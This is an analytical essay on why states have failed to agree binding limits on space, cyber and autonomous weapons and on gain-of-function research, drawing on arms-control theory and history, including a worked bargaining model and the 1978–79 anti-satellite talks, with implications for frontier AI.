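# Dangerous dual-use technologies without a binding international agreement, and what they imply for frontier AI

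## Which technologies are in question, and what law covers them already?

A dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. A rocket that launches a weather satellite has much in common with one that carries a warhead, and software that finds security holes in a computer network can help an engineer fix them or an intruder exploit them. States have been negotiating about such technologies since the 1950s. They agreed to treaties with inspectors for nuclear materials and toxic chemicals. Talks on four other technologies have produced far less, and for one of the four they barely began.

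Space weapons are devices, in orbit or on Earth, that can destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, and devices in orbit that can strike the Earth. *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (1991), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a similar definition, which covers anti-satellite weapons wherever they are launched from. Cyber weapons are programs a state uses to break into, disable or damage another state's computer systems. Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and the experiments at issue are those that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal.

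The record of these four technologies matters for a fifth, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposals now exist for international limits on frontier AI, but it is unclear whether the obstacles that stopped earlier agreements would also stop an agreement on it. Frontier AI is a different subject from autonomous weapons. A weapon can pick its own targets with fairly simple software, whereas Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* compares AI in general to electricity or the internal combustion engine, with countless uses outside war.

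### Arms control, binding rules and verification

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Treaties that fit this definition differ in what they restrict. New START let the United States and Russia keep nuclear weapons but capped their number. The ban on anti-personnel mines forbids the weapon but not the underlying technology, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the technology itself from spreading.

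A binding agreement is a treaty, or a protocol to an existing treaty, that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Norms, declarations and codes of conduct do not create legal obligations. States that don't join a binding agreement have no obligations under it, and most arms treaties let members leave. For example, any party to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 can withdraw on one year's notice.

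Lamberth and Scharre think the legal form of a limit matters little, and that states keep to limits mainly because they fear a rival would answer a violation in kind. They point to the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports, and to the unspoken restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. By contrast, armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty. These selected examples cannot settle the point alone, and Lamberth and Scharre grant that formal agreements help states coordinate and make expectations clear. But the examples show that states may limit a technology even without a treaty.

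Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. For the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence collection, including satellites. The mine ban has no formal inspections but requires its members to be open about destroying their stocks. Inspectors who confirm that a state is complying may also learn things that would help in a war against it, and this trade-off is central to explanations of why rivals fail to agree.

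### The forums and the consensus rule

Most of the diplomacy on the four technologies runs through a handful of bodies:

- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and its meetings in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons.
- The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, is a standing body of 65 states for negotiating disarmament treaties, with space weapons on its agenda.
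- The UN General Assembly gives every UN member one vote and passes resolutions on all these subjects, which recommend action to states without obliging them to take it.
- The meetings of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) review that treaty and discuss how to strengthen it.

All of these except the General Assembly work by consensus, which means a decision passes unless any state objects. The rule is defensible because a weapons treaty may achieve little without the states that own the weapons. But it also gives a reluctant state influence over each word of a text long before anyone reaches a decision.

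A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the CCW's review conference of November 2026 agreed to something weaker. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft through the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still called for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected both to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his account of who was to blame is not neutral. However, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026),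 describes the same outcome, a softened agreement to keep talking for two years.

The Conference on Disarmament has fared worse. It and its predecessors helped to shape the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to UN News' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024). But since August 1996 it has agreed on a programme of work in only two years, 1998 and 2009, according to a 2022 entry in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*. Without a programme it cannot start substantive work. Its members disagree about which subject should come first, and some will not move forward on one subject without progress on another. The Conference itself referred to a "longstanding impasse" in a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

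A vote can get a treaty adopted despite a veto, but it cannot make a state join. The Conference's talks on a treaty against nuclear test explosions ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. A month later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote, which Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) calls an unusual ending. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not. Thirty years on, it is still not in force, although the blog reports that all its signatories comply with it.

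A General Assembly vote also cannot make another body negotiate. In 1984 the Assembly called for a committee of the Conference on Disarmament to work on preventing an arms race in space. The vote was 150 to none, with only the United States abstaining. The Conference set up the committee the next year, and the Assembly kept asking for negotiations, but according to UNIDIR none had taken place as of 1991. Members had to agree on the committee's mandate again each year, and the mandate they could agree on went no further than identifying the issues.

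### Four outcomes

The absence of an effective binding agreement can come about in four ways, and they call for different explanations.

States have proposed treaties on space weapons and autonomous weapons, and other states have blocked them. Most UN members want a treaty on space weapons, and Russia and China have submitted a draft, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. Cyber weapons are a less clear case because Russia has circulated a draft convention, but no forum has opened negotiations on it, so its opponents have not needed to veto a text.

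In other cases, states agree to a treaty without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. The Outer Space Treaty has almost no verification either. Under Article X, a party need only consider a request to observe the flight of a space object, so Lamberth and Scharre overstate the duty when they write that parties must let others view their launches. They also describe a duty to allow visits to facilities on the moon, which Article XII does impose, subject to reciprocity and advance notice. No article provides for inspecting satellites in orbit, where a hidden weapon would matter most.

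Legal limits can also disappear when treaties break down or states leave them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union bears most directly on space, because it barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in orbit. Russia told the Conference on Disarmament that this clause partly filled the gap in space law, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British research group. The gap reopened when the United States left the treaty in 2002. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) adds two more examples: the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which broke down amid disputes over newer missiles and drones, and the Open Skies Treaty on reconnaissance flights, which both the United States and Russia abandoned.

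Finally, a technology may have no serious treaty proposal at all. Gain-of-function research is the clearest example. Hardly anyone has proposed a treaty on it, so vetoes of failed proposals can't explain why there isn't one.

### The law that already applies

None of the four technologies is lawless. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Technology | First binding proposal | Present status | Law that already applies |
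|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons | Mexican outline treaty, 1963; Soviet draft on weapons of any kind, 1981 | No treaty on conventional weapons in orbit or on anti-satellite weapons | Outer Space Treaty; UN Charter; law of armed conflict |
| Cyber weapons | Russian draft convention, 2011, after a non-binding UN resolution in 1998 | Voluntary norms; treaties on cybercrime, none on states' weapons | UN Charter; law of armed conflict |
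| Autonomous weapons | Austria, Brazil and Chile, 2018: mandate to negotiate a binding instrument | Expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, legal form open | Law of armed conflict; UN Charter |
| Gain-of-function research | Hardly any; no draft treaty on the research has reached negotiation | National rules and voluntary guidance | BWC, which bans weapons but permits peaceful research |

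Two bodies of law recur across these technologies, the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. The Charter bars states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the conduct of fighting. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive relative to the military gain. Both bodies of law are mainly about what a state does with a weapon. A state that builds, tests and stores a new weapon usually breaks neither, and most proposals for new treaties aim to fill that gap. The Outer Space Treaty goes further than these general rules by restricting what states may place in orbit, and the BWC does so by restricting what they may possess.

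Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but on the moon and other celestial bodies it also forbids military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of "any type of weapons". Article III applies international law, including the UN Charter, to everything states do in space. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty had 115 parties in June 2024, does not define weapons of mass destruction and does not stop ballistic missiles from passing through space. This last exception is large, because a missile may spend up to 80 per cent of its flight in space, according to estimates cited by UNIDIR.

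The wording of the Outer Space Treaty does not support a ban on every kind of weapon in space, since it uses the phrase "any type of weapons" for the moon but not for orbit. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts nevertheless infer such a ban from the treaty's emphasis on peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's original sponsors, did not interpret it that way. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote in the UN General Assembly's *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Stationing of Weapons* (1981) that existing agreements did not rule out stationing weapons other than those of mass destruction, and he attached a draft treaty against weapons "of any kind" in orbit.

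Cyber weapons have no such treaty. Nelson writes that malware typically falls outside existing regulations, but she is writing about arms control and export controls, and general international law still applies. In 2013 a UN group of government experts, with American, Russian and Chinese members, agreed that the UN Charter applies to states' conduct in cyberspace. States have not settled when an intrusion becomes a use of force. The closest thing to a control on the tools themselves is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member governments coordinate their national export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. A 2013 attempt to add network-penetration software ran into the dual-use problem. Companies protested that the broad wording would hamper sharing information about threats and paying "bug bounties" to researchers who report flaws. The US government had to start again before members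 agreed on workable controls.

Governments disagree over whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Russia holds that the law of armed conflict already covers them, while most governments at the CCW maintain that it was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The majority's concern has a real basis, because the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage require a judgement about a particular attack. The ICRC observes that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The law still applies to that user, but complying with it requires knowledge the user may lack.

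The BWC governs gain-of-function research. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the test is purpose, the treaty permits an experiment that makes an influenza virus spread more easily in order to prepare a vaccine, even if the resulting virus would be as dangerous as a weapon. States have argued for decades about whether to add inspections to the BWC, but they have hardly ever considered a binding treaty to limit the research itself.

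## Why do rivals fail to agree on limits that would leave both better off?

The reasons states have argued for so long about inspections under the BWC also apply outside biology. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) bases a general explanation of why rivals keep arming, when an agreement would leave both better off, on the danger that inspectors will learn too much.

Arming is puzzling because it is expensive and rivals can partly foresee its results. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of world output. States buy weapons largely to get better terms in their disputes. Suppose two states quarrel over a stretch of sea, and both expect that after ten years of building ships they would divide it 60 to 40. They could agree on that division now and save the money. Political scientists have long asked why states fight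 wars instead of making such deals, but wars are uncommon, whereas nearly every state arms.

Coe and Vaynman think the fear that the other side will cheat in secret is only part of the reason rivals fail to agree on limits. A state cannot directly observe a rival leader's resolve, but it can inspect the rival's factories if the rival allows it. With enough access, inspectors would spot a violation almost at once, and their government could respond before the violation mattered. Neither side would need to trust the other, even if one had aggressive aims. So fear of cheating can explain the absence of a deal only if something also stops states from allowing that access.

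On this account, the *transparency–security trade-off* stops rivals from agreeing. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no prohibited missiles may also learn how the base is guarded, what else is stored there and how best to attack it. A workable agreement must reveal enough to convince the monitoring state that its rival is complying, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or out-arm that rival. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements.

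### When a deal can hold without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model the argument as a game between state B, which could arm, and state A, which watches it. The two bargain over a set of issues worth 1 in every round, and the rounds go on indefinitely. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, which may be war, sanctions, covert intervention or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may succeed in that round, but if it fails, B has to pay again for another chance. B reveals a success immediately, because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A may not notice a failed attempt.

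Without a deal, B arms whenever arming pays, and A either puts up with it or resorts to conflict. Both outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, A gives B a better share than it would otherwise get, for as long as A sees no sign of arming. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites, Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement a closed deal, and it is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

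The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next round's payoffs compared with this round's, and lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that B's investment succeeds within one round.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what one round of investment costs B.
- S is the surplus, meaning the total value the two states save by keeping the deal instead of falling back on life without one.
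- W is the value B can expect from conflict once it is newly armed.
- V is the value B is left with if A catches it and ends the deal.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. With probability λ the investment works and B moves from V to W one round later (hence the δ), and B pays k for the attempt. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus S as a reward for complying, since any more would make A prefer to end the deal. A withdraws the reward if it learns of the cheating, which happens if B succeeds (probability λ) or if B fails but A detects the attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)).

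As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.2, S = 4 and W − V = 9. The temptation to cheat is then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 9 = 1.51. If A detects cheating 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.28 × 4 = 1.06, less than the temptation, so B would cheat and A has no reason to sign. If A detects cheating half the time, the loss rises to 0.95 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.28 and the deal holds. The threshold is a detection rate of about 25 per cent. Detection that is far from certain can therefore still deter cheating if the surplus at stake is large enough.

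The threshold rises steeply as arming gets faster. If B's chance of success in a round doubles to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, A has to detect about 75 per cent of failed attempts instead of 25. A weapon that shifts the balance of power more (a larger W − V) also requires closer monitoring. If a weapon resembles something civilian, the same spies and satellites produce a lower τ. Coe and Vaynman compare warships with cyber weapons of similar military impact. A closed deal should be easier for warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

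### When inspectors make a deal unsafe

If A cannot see enough on its own, B can admit inspectors, accept surveillance flights or hand over records. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. B weighs secret cheating as before, but with a higher τ. S and V can also change, because A can now use what its inspectors have learned and start a conflict while B is still exposed. A will stay in the deal only if it gets at least as much as it would from that conflict.

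To extend the earlier example, with δ = 0.95 all rounds together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that without a deal, conflict would leave A with 11 and B with 5 and destroy the remaining 4, so S = 4. If a newly armed B could expect 14, then W − V = 9. Now suppose inspections teach A enough to raise its value of conflict from 11 to 14, while B's stays at 5. A could then strike accurately and with few losses, so conflict would destroy only 1 and the surplus S would fall from 4 to 1. Even if A detects every attempt to arm (τ = 1), B's expected loss from cheating is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, still below the temptation of 1.51. With these numbers, perfect monitoring deters cheating only if S stays above about 1.6.

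A deal can also fail when the surplus does not shrink. B can always expel the inspectors openly and then arm. A would react at once, but it would no longer have an exposed opponent to strike. Suppose inspections raise A's value from conflict to 14 and cut B's to 2, so that S is still 4. Inspectors would now detect enough to deter secret cheating. But to stay in the deal, A needs at least 0.95 × 14 = 13.3 from the rounds ahead, and B needs at least the 6.26 it could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming. Together they need 19.56, but the rounds ahead are worth only 19. Coe and Vaynman use this requirement to define the highest level of openness that B can safely accept. An open deal is possible only if that level is higher than the level of detection needed to deter cheating.

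Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon and however slow A's response. If B cheated, A would be no worse off than without a deal, since B would have armed anyway, and both would have saved money until then. The proofs in their appendix depend on rounds being so short that B can make very little progress before A reacts. The one-in-five chance of success in the example is already high by that standard. The guarantee is weaker where a state could gain a decisive lead in a single undetected step.

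Other simplifications matter less, or affect the result in a known direction. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming. They leave out false alarms, but note that frequent ones would make deals harder, because A would sometimes punish B even though B had complied. Their main model lets only one side arm, and the appendix extends it to two. Neither version covers an agreement among dozens of states, where a country may worry about several rivals at once and someone has to bear the burden of punishing a violator.

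### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms contests. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension on its own. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years after it, and outsiders learned of the concealed parts only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

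More intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, but they would have put Saddam at risk. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to enter the presidential palaces, where Saddam lived and which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

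The Iraq case is good evidence that a government with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. They describe American policy as aimed largely at Iraq's weapons, but the United States was also working to remove Saddam and might not have stopped once it was sure he had disarmed.

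The years between the world wars offer a cleaner comparison, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon at once. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Limits on air and land forces would have required inspections, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained reserves that no count of its standing army would reveal. Both Britain and France believed that inspections had worked when the victors imposed them on Germany after 1918.

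Britain nevertheless resisted inspections of its own forces. Internal papers show that the Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise, under the Locarno treaty, to defend it against Germany. The United States did not want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines. These reasons were given privately at the time, so they are stronger evidence than the arguments diplomats made in public.

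Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been much easier to check than a ban on military ones alone. But the civilian economy would have lost the value of motor transport. Any state that wants to limit a dual-use technology without intrusive inspections faces a similar choice. Even limits that are easy to monitor may not last. The naval treaties held back battleship building for over a decade, until political change in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them.

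Both superpowers understood the trade-off between verification and secrecy early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets, and it recommended limiting inspections. The missile agreements that followed came either when satellites could verify compliance or when negotiators found inspection procedures that protected other secrets.

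The three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in important places. But it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. How often it is the decisive obstacle is also unknown, because Coe and Vaynman did not draw their cases from a full list of failed negotiations.

The theory also implies that the trade-off can ease. Better sensors let states check compliance from a distance. More open societies have fewer secrets to lose, so two open rivals should find agreement easier than two closed ones. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state is complying, though the CIA's use of the UN inspectors in Iraq shows why a government might doubt that its other secrets would be kept.

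### Which technologies make the trade-off worst?

Coe and Vaynman treat the trade-off as more severe for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why. They point out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so being dual-use cannot by itself distinguish the technologies that got treaties from those that did not. They use two other properties instead.

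*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the objects' size and appearance, whether military and civilian versions share the same development and production process, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly a state can turn a civilian version into a military one. Low distinguishability creates the *detection problem*, in which a state can cheat in plain sight and its rivals need much closer monitoring.

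*Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. A cheap technology with many uses tends to be highly integrated. Inspecting a highly integrated technology reveals more than the agreement covers, which is the *disclosure problem*. For example, inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory is not building armed drones would see the wider industrial base for all military drones, which a rival could later target or sabotage. They might also learn trade secrets about power systems that sell well in civilian drones.

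The two properties give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe classified every technology that, by their definition, states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They counted 24 technologies but 29 episodes, because a few technologies changed character over time. The counts below come from their results table.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
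|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles expected. 2 episodes, both with an agreement (long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology) | Detection problem. 6 episodes, 3 with an agreement (among them nuclear and chemical technology) |
| **High integration** | Disclosure problem. 16 episodes, all with some agreement (among them aircraft, warships and artillery) | Both problems, the "dead zone". 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

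The five episodes in the dead zone are:

- cyber weapons, 1969–2020, where states considered limits but agreed to none;
- drones, 2006–2020, with the same result;
- motor vehicles, 1885–2020, with no agreements;
- space technology, 1970–2020, where repeated superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons failed;
- biological technology, 1953–2020, where states agreed to the BWC but not to any means of verifying it.

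This result is useful here because cyber weapons, modern space systems and modern biology all fall in the worst category, and Vaynman and Volpe can explain what is difficult about each without relying on the political disputes of a particular decade. They aim to isolate technology's effect from the balance of power, domestic politics and other factors in a negotiation, and do not claim that technology decides the outcome.

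The table also suggests that distinguishability matters more than integration. All 18 episodes with distinguishable technology produced some kind of agreement, including three that victors imposed on defeated states. Only 4 of the 11 episodes with indistinguishable technology did. High integration alone hardly seems to prevent agreements, since states placed some limit on all 16 technologies that were distinguishable and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe would reply that integration shapes the form of an agreement, and there is evidence for this, since in eight of those 16 cases states relied on their own intelligence and admitted no inspectors. But the claim that high integration turns a difficult case into a hopeless one rests on only 11 episodes, with agreements in three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration.

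The classification depends on judgement. No accepted list of military technologies exists, so Vaynman and Volpe had to decide what counts as one technology, when it changed character, and how to weigh features that suggested different classifications. They published a codebook and case studies so that others can check their decisions. They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The absence of any contrary case is a reason for other researchers to repeat the coding.

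Vaynman and Volpe code chemical and biological technology the same way. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and integration is low in the military but high in the civilian economy. Yet they place chemical technology among the cases with a surmountable detection problem, where they expect inspections, and modern biology in the "dead zone", where they expect failure. Those placements match what happened, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. But something other than the two coded properties must account for the difference, because they are the same for both technologies.

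The BWC is a partial exception. Under the theory, states should reach no agreement in the dead zone, yet they agreed to a complete ban. Vaynman and Volpe rate the episode as moderate support because the treaty lacks verification, which is what severe detection and disclosure problems would produce. This reading is reasonable, but it loosens the prediction, because either a missing treaty or a weak one would then support it. The motor vehicle case is doubtful for a different reason. The table records that states considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space and failed to agree, but for motor vehicles it records only that there were no agreements. Few people wanted a treaty on motor vehicles, so its absence is poor evidence of an obstacle.

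Vaynman and Volpe left several kinds of technology out of the data: components such as microprocessors, technologies such as electricity that enable or improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and the means of production. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and, with no treaties limiting them, would have seemed to confirm the theory. Vaynman and Volpe thought that would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies anyway. Excluding them was a careful choice, but it makes it harder to extend the result to AI, as Vaynman and Volpe do in their closing argument. They describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities, which is a kind they had excluded.

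For the dead zone, they also suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they build or own. The effects of an action are often visible when the capability behind it is not. But other states can then respond only after the damage has occurred.

### Do states want the limit in the first place?

Both theories assume that rivals would gain from a limit if they could verify it. Lamberth and Scharre do not assume this, and argue that an agreement's success depends on whether states want it as well as whether it is feasible. They treat verification as only one part of feasibility.

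Lamberth and Scharre define desirability as a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which may mean that it causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians or threatens political stability. Bullets that leave glass fragments in the body, invisible to X-rays, are horrible and offer armies no special advantage, so states gave up little by banning them. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have agreed to abolish only chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are much more useful to their owners. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

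Coe and Vaynman would disagree about why value matters. In their model, a more valuable weapon increases the temptation to cheat, so a deal requires more monitoring. But a state that expects to win an arms race should still prefer a limit if its rival compensates it with a settlement as good as the one it would expect from winning, because it avoids the cost of the race. The dispute is over whether rivals can arrange this in practice. In the model, they divide a prize that can be cut into shares of any size. Real governments would have to trade concessions over borders, alliances or sanctions for restraint in a particular weapon, and a leader who made such concessions before the other side had built anything would find them hard to justify at home. If such compensation is unavailable, a state with a lead may refuse a limit even when it could verify compliance perfectly.

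Military value is also a weak explanation when judged in hindsight, because a weapon that states have given up looks less useful than one they kept. Testing whether it affects agreement would require knowing what governments thought a weapon was worth before they began to negotiate.

Lamberth and Scharre say the feasibility of an agreement depends on four things: whether states agree clearly on what they are limiting, can comply, can verify each other's compliance, and are few enough for agreement to be practical. They use the bombing of cities to show why complying can be difficult. Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, and at first both bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz, ending the restraint. Better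 inspections would not have helped, because either side could break the rule by accident.

Complete bans on a weapon are clearer than partial ones, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that they have generally survived wartime better than rules that allow some uses and forbid others. In Coe and Vaynman's model of weapons that states hold in peacetime, however, a cap of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few extra warheads matter much less to a state that already has a hundred than to one that should have none. The two claims are compatible, since soldiers in battle need a rule they can recognise, while inspectors in peacetime need to catch violations large enough to matter. But negotiators may not be able to get both a simple rule and modest inspections.

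Governments also guess wrongly about how new weapons will develop, a problem that neither model captures well. The treaty that failed to keep poison gas out of the First World War covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowed. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade bombing "undefended" cities before anyone knew how poorly air defences would protect defended ones. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers avoided such guesses by prohibiting weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's power, and it has held so far. Acting early can also have an advantage, because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon.

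### Why agreements come when they do

A technology's properties and military value change slowly, so neither can easily explain why talks that have been stuck for years suddenly succeed. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman looks for the answer in domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including demilitarised zones and terms imposed on defeated states, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Even by this broad count, agreements are only slightly more frequent than wars between states.

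Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's politics turn volatile, for example when a new leader takes power or unrest spreads, because other governments become less sure of what they believed about it. Political scientists usually hold the opposite view, that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. States that had trusted the rival to show restraint informally may hedge by writing the understanding down and adding some light monitoring. States that had been sure the rival would cheat had no reason to negotiate. If they come to see the odds of cheating as roughly even, the possible gains become worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring in case the old belief was right.

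Two rivals can reach an agreement before either knows whether political change in the other is for the better. In late 1986 advisers in Moscow were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, and in September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Three months later the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

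Political upheaval is far more common than arms control, however, so it can be only one of the causes. She claims that volatility makes an agreement more likely on average, and the agreement still needs a form of monitoring that both sides can accept. Where inspections would reveal too much, a new government in a rival state may reopen the talks without making it any safer to let inspectors in.

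## Why has no treaty banned conventional and anti-satellite weapons in space?

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed anti-satellite weapons several more times after their first talks failed, and the danger of inspections came up each time. The declassified records show that this danger was a real obstacle and that the two sides also disagreed about much else.

### What the law forbids in orbit

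The Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit does not cover most of the weapons that could destroy a satellite. *ASAT Arms Control* ("ASAT" is short for anti-satellite), part of a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes these gaps. The table combines its findings with later changes.

| Weapon or activity | Position under arms treaties |
|---|---|
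| Nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbidden since 1967 |
| Nuclear-armed interceptor that climbs straight to a satellite without entering orbit | Allowed, but a 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space |
| Conventional weapon in orbit, for use against satellites | Allowed |
| Conventional anti-satellite missile launched from the ground or an aircraft | Allowed |
| Missile defences in orbit | Forbidden to the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) from 1972 to 2002, allowed since |

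The 1967 treaty needed no inspectors because American officials believed their own intelligence could pick out a satellite carrying a bomb. Satellites then did only a few things, and military ones looked and behaved differently from scientific ones. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1966 American report on Soviet "bombs in orbit", which concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". Both sides could also already strike each other with ordinary missiles, so neither gave up much by agreeing to keep bombs out of orbit.

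Until the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also covered any anti-satellite weapon that could stop a long-range missile, but not less capable ones. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles from states such as Iran and North Korea, and that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time.

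### The talks of 1978 and 1979

The United States was the first to test a weapon against a satellite, in 1959, and kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands during the 1960s. By the late 1970s it had retired them, while the Soviet Union was testing a non-nuclear interceptor that American officials considered operational. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed that both countries give up such weapons. The same month, the Pentagon announced that it was speeding up its military space programmes. The two countries held talks in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979.

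American officials doubted from the beginning that they could verify a ban. In the records Vaynman and Volpe collected, senior officials warned in August 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult because so many space systems built for other purposes could also serve as weapons. The Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, was the main example. A craft that can meet a satellite in orbit to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put it on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused because they regarded it as a civilian vehicle, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that claim. The Americans, in turn, suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons.

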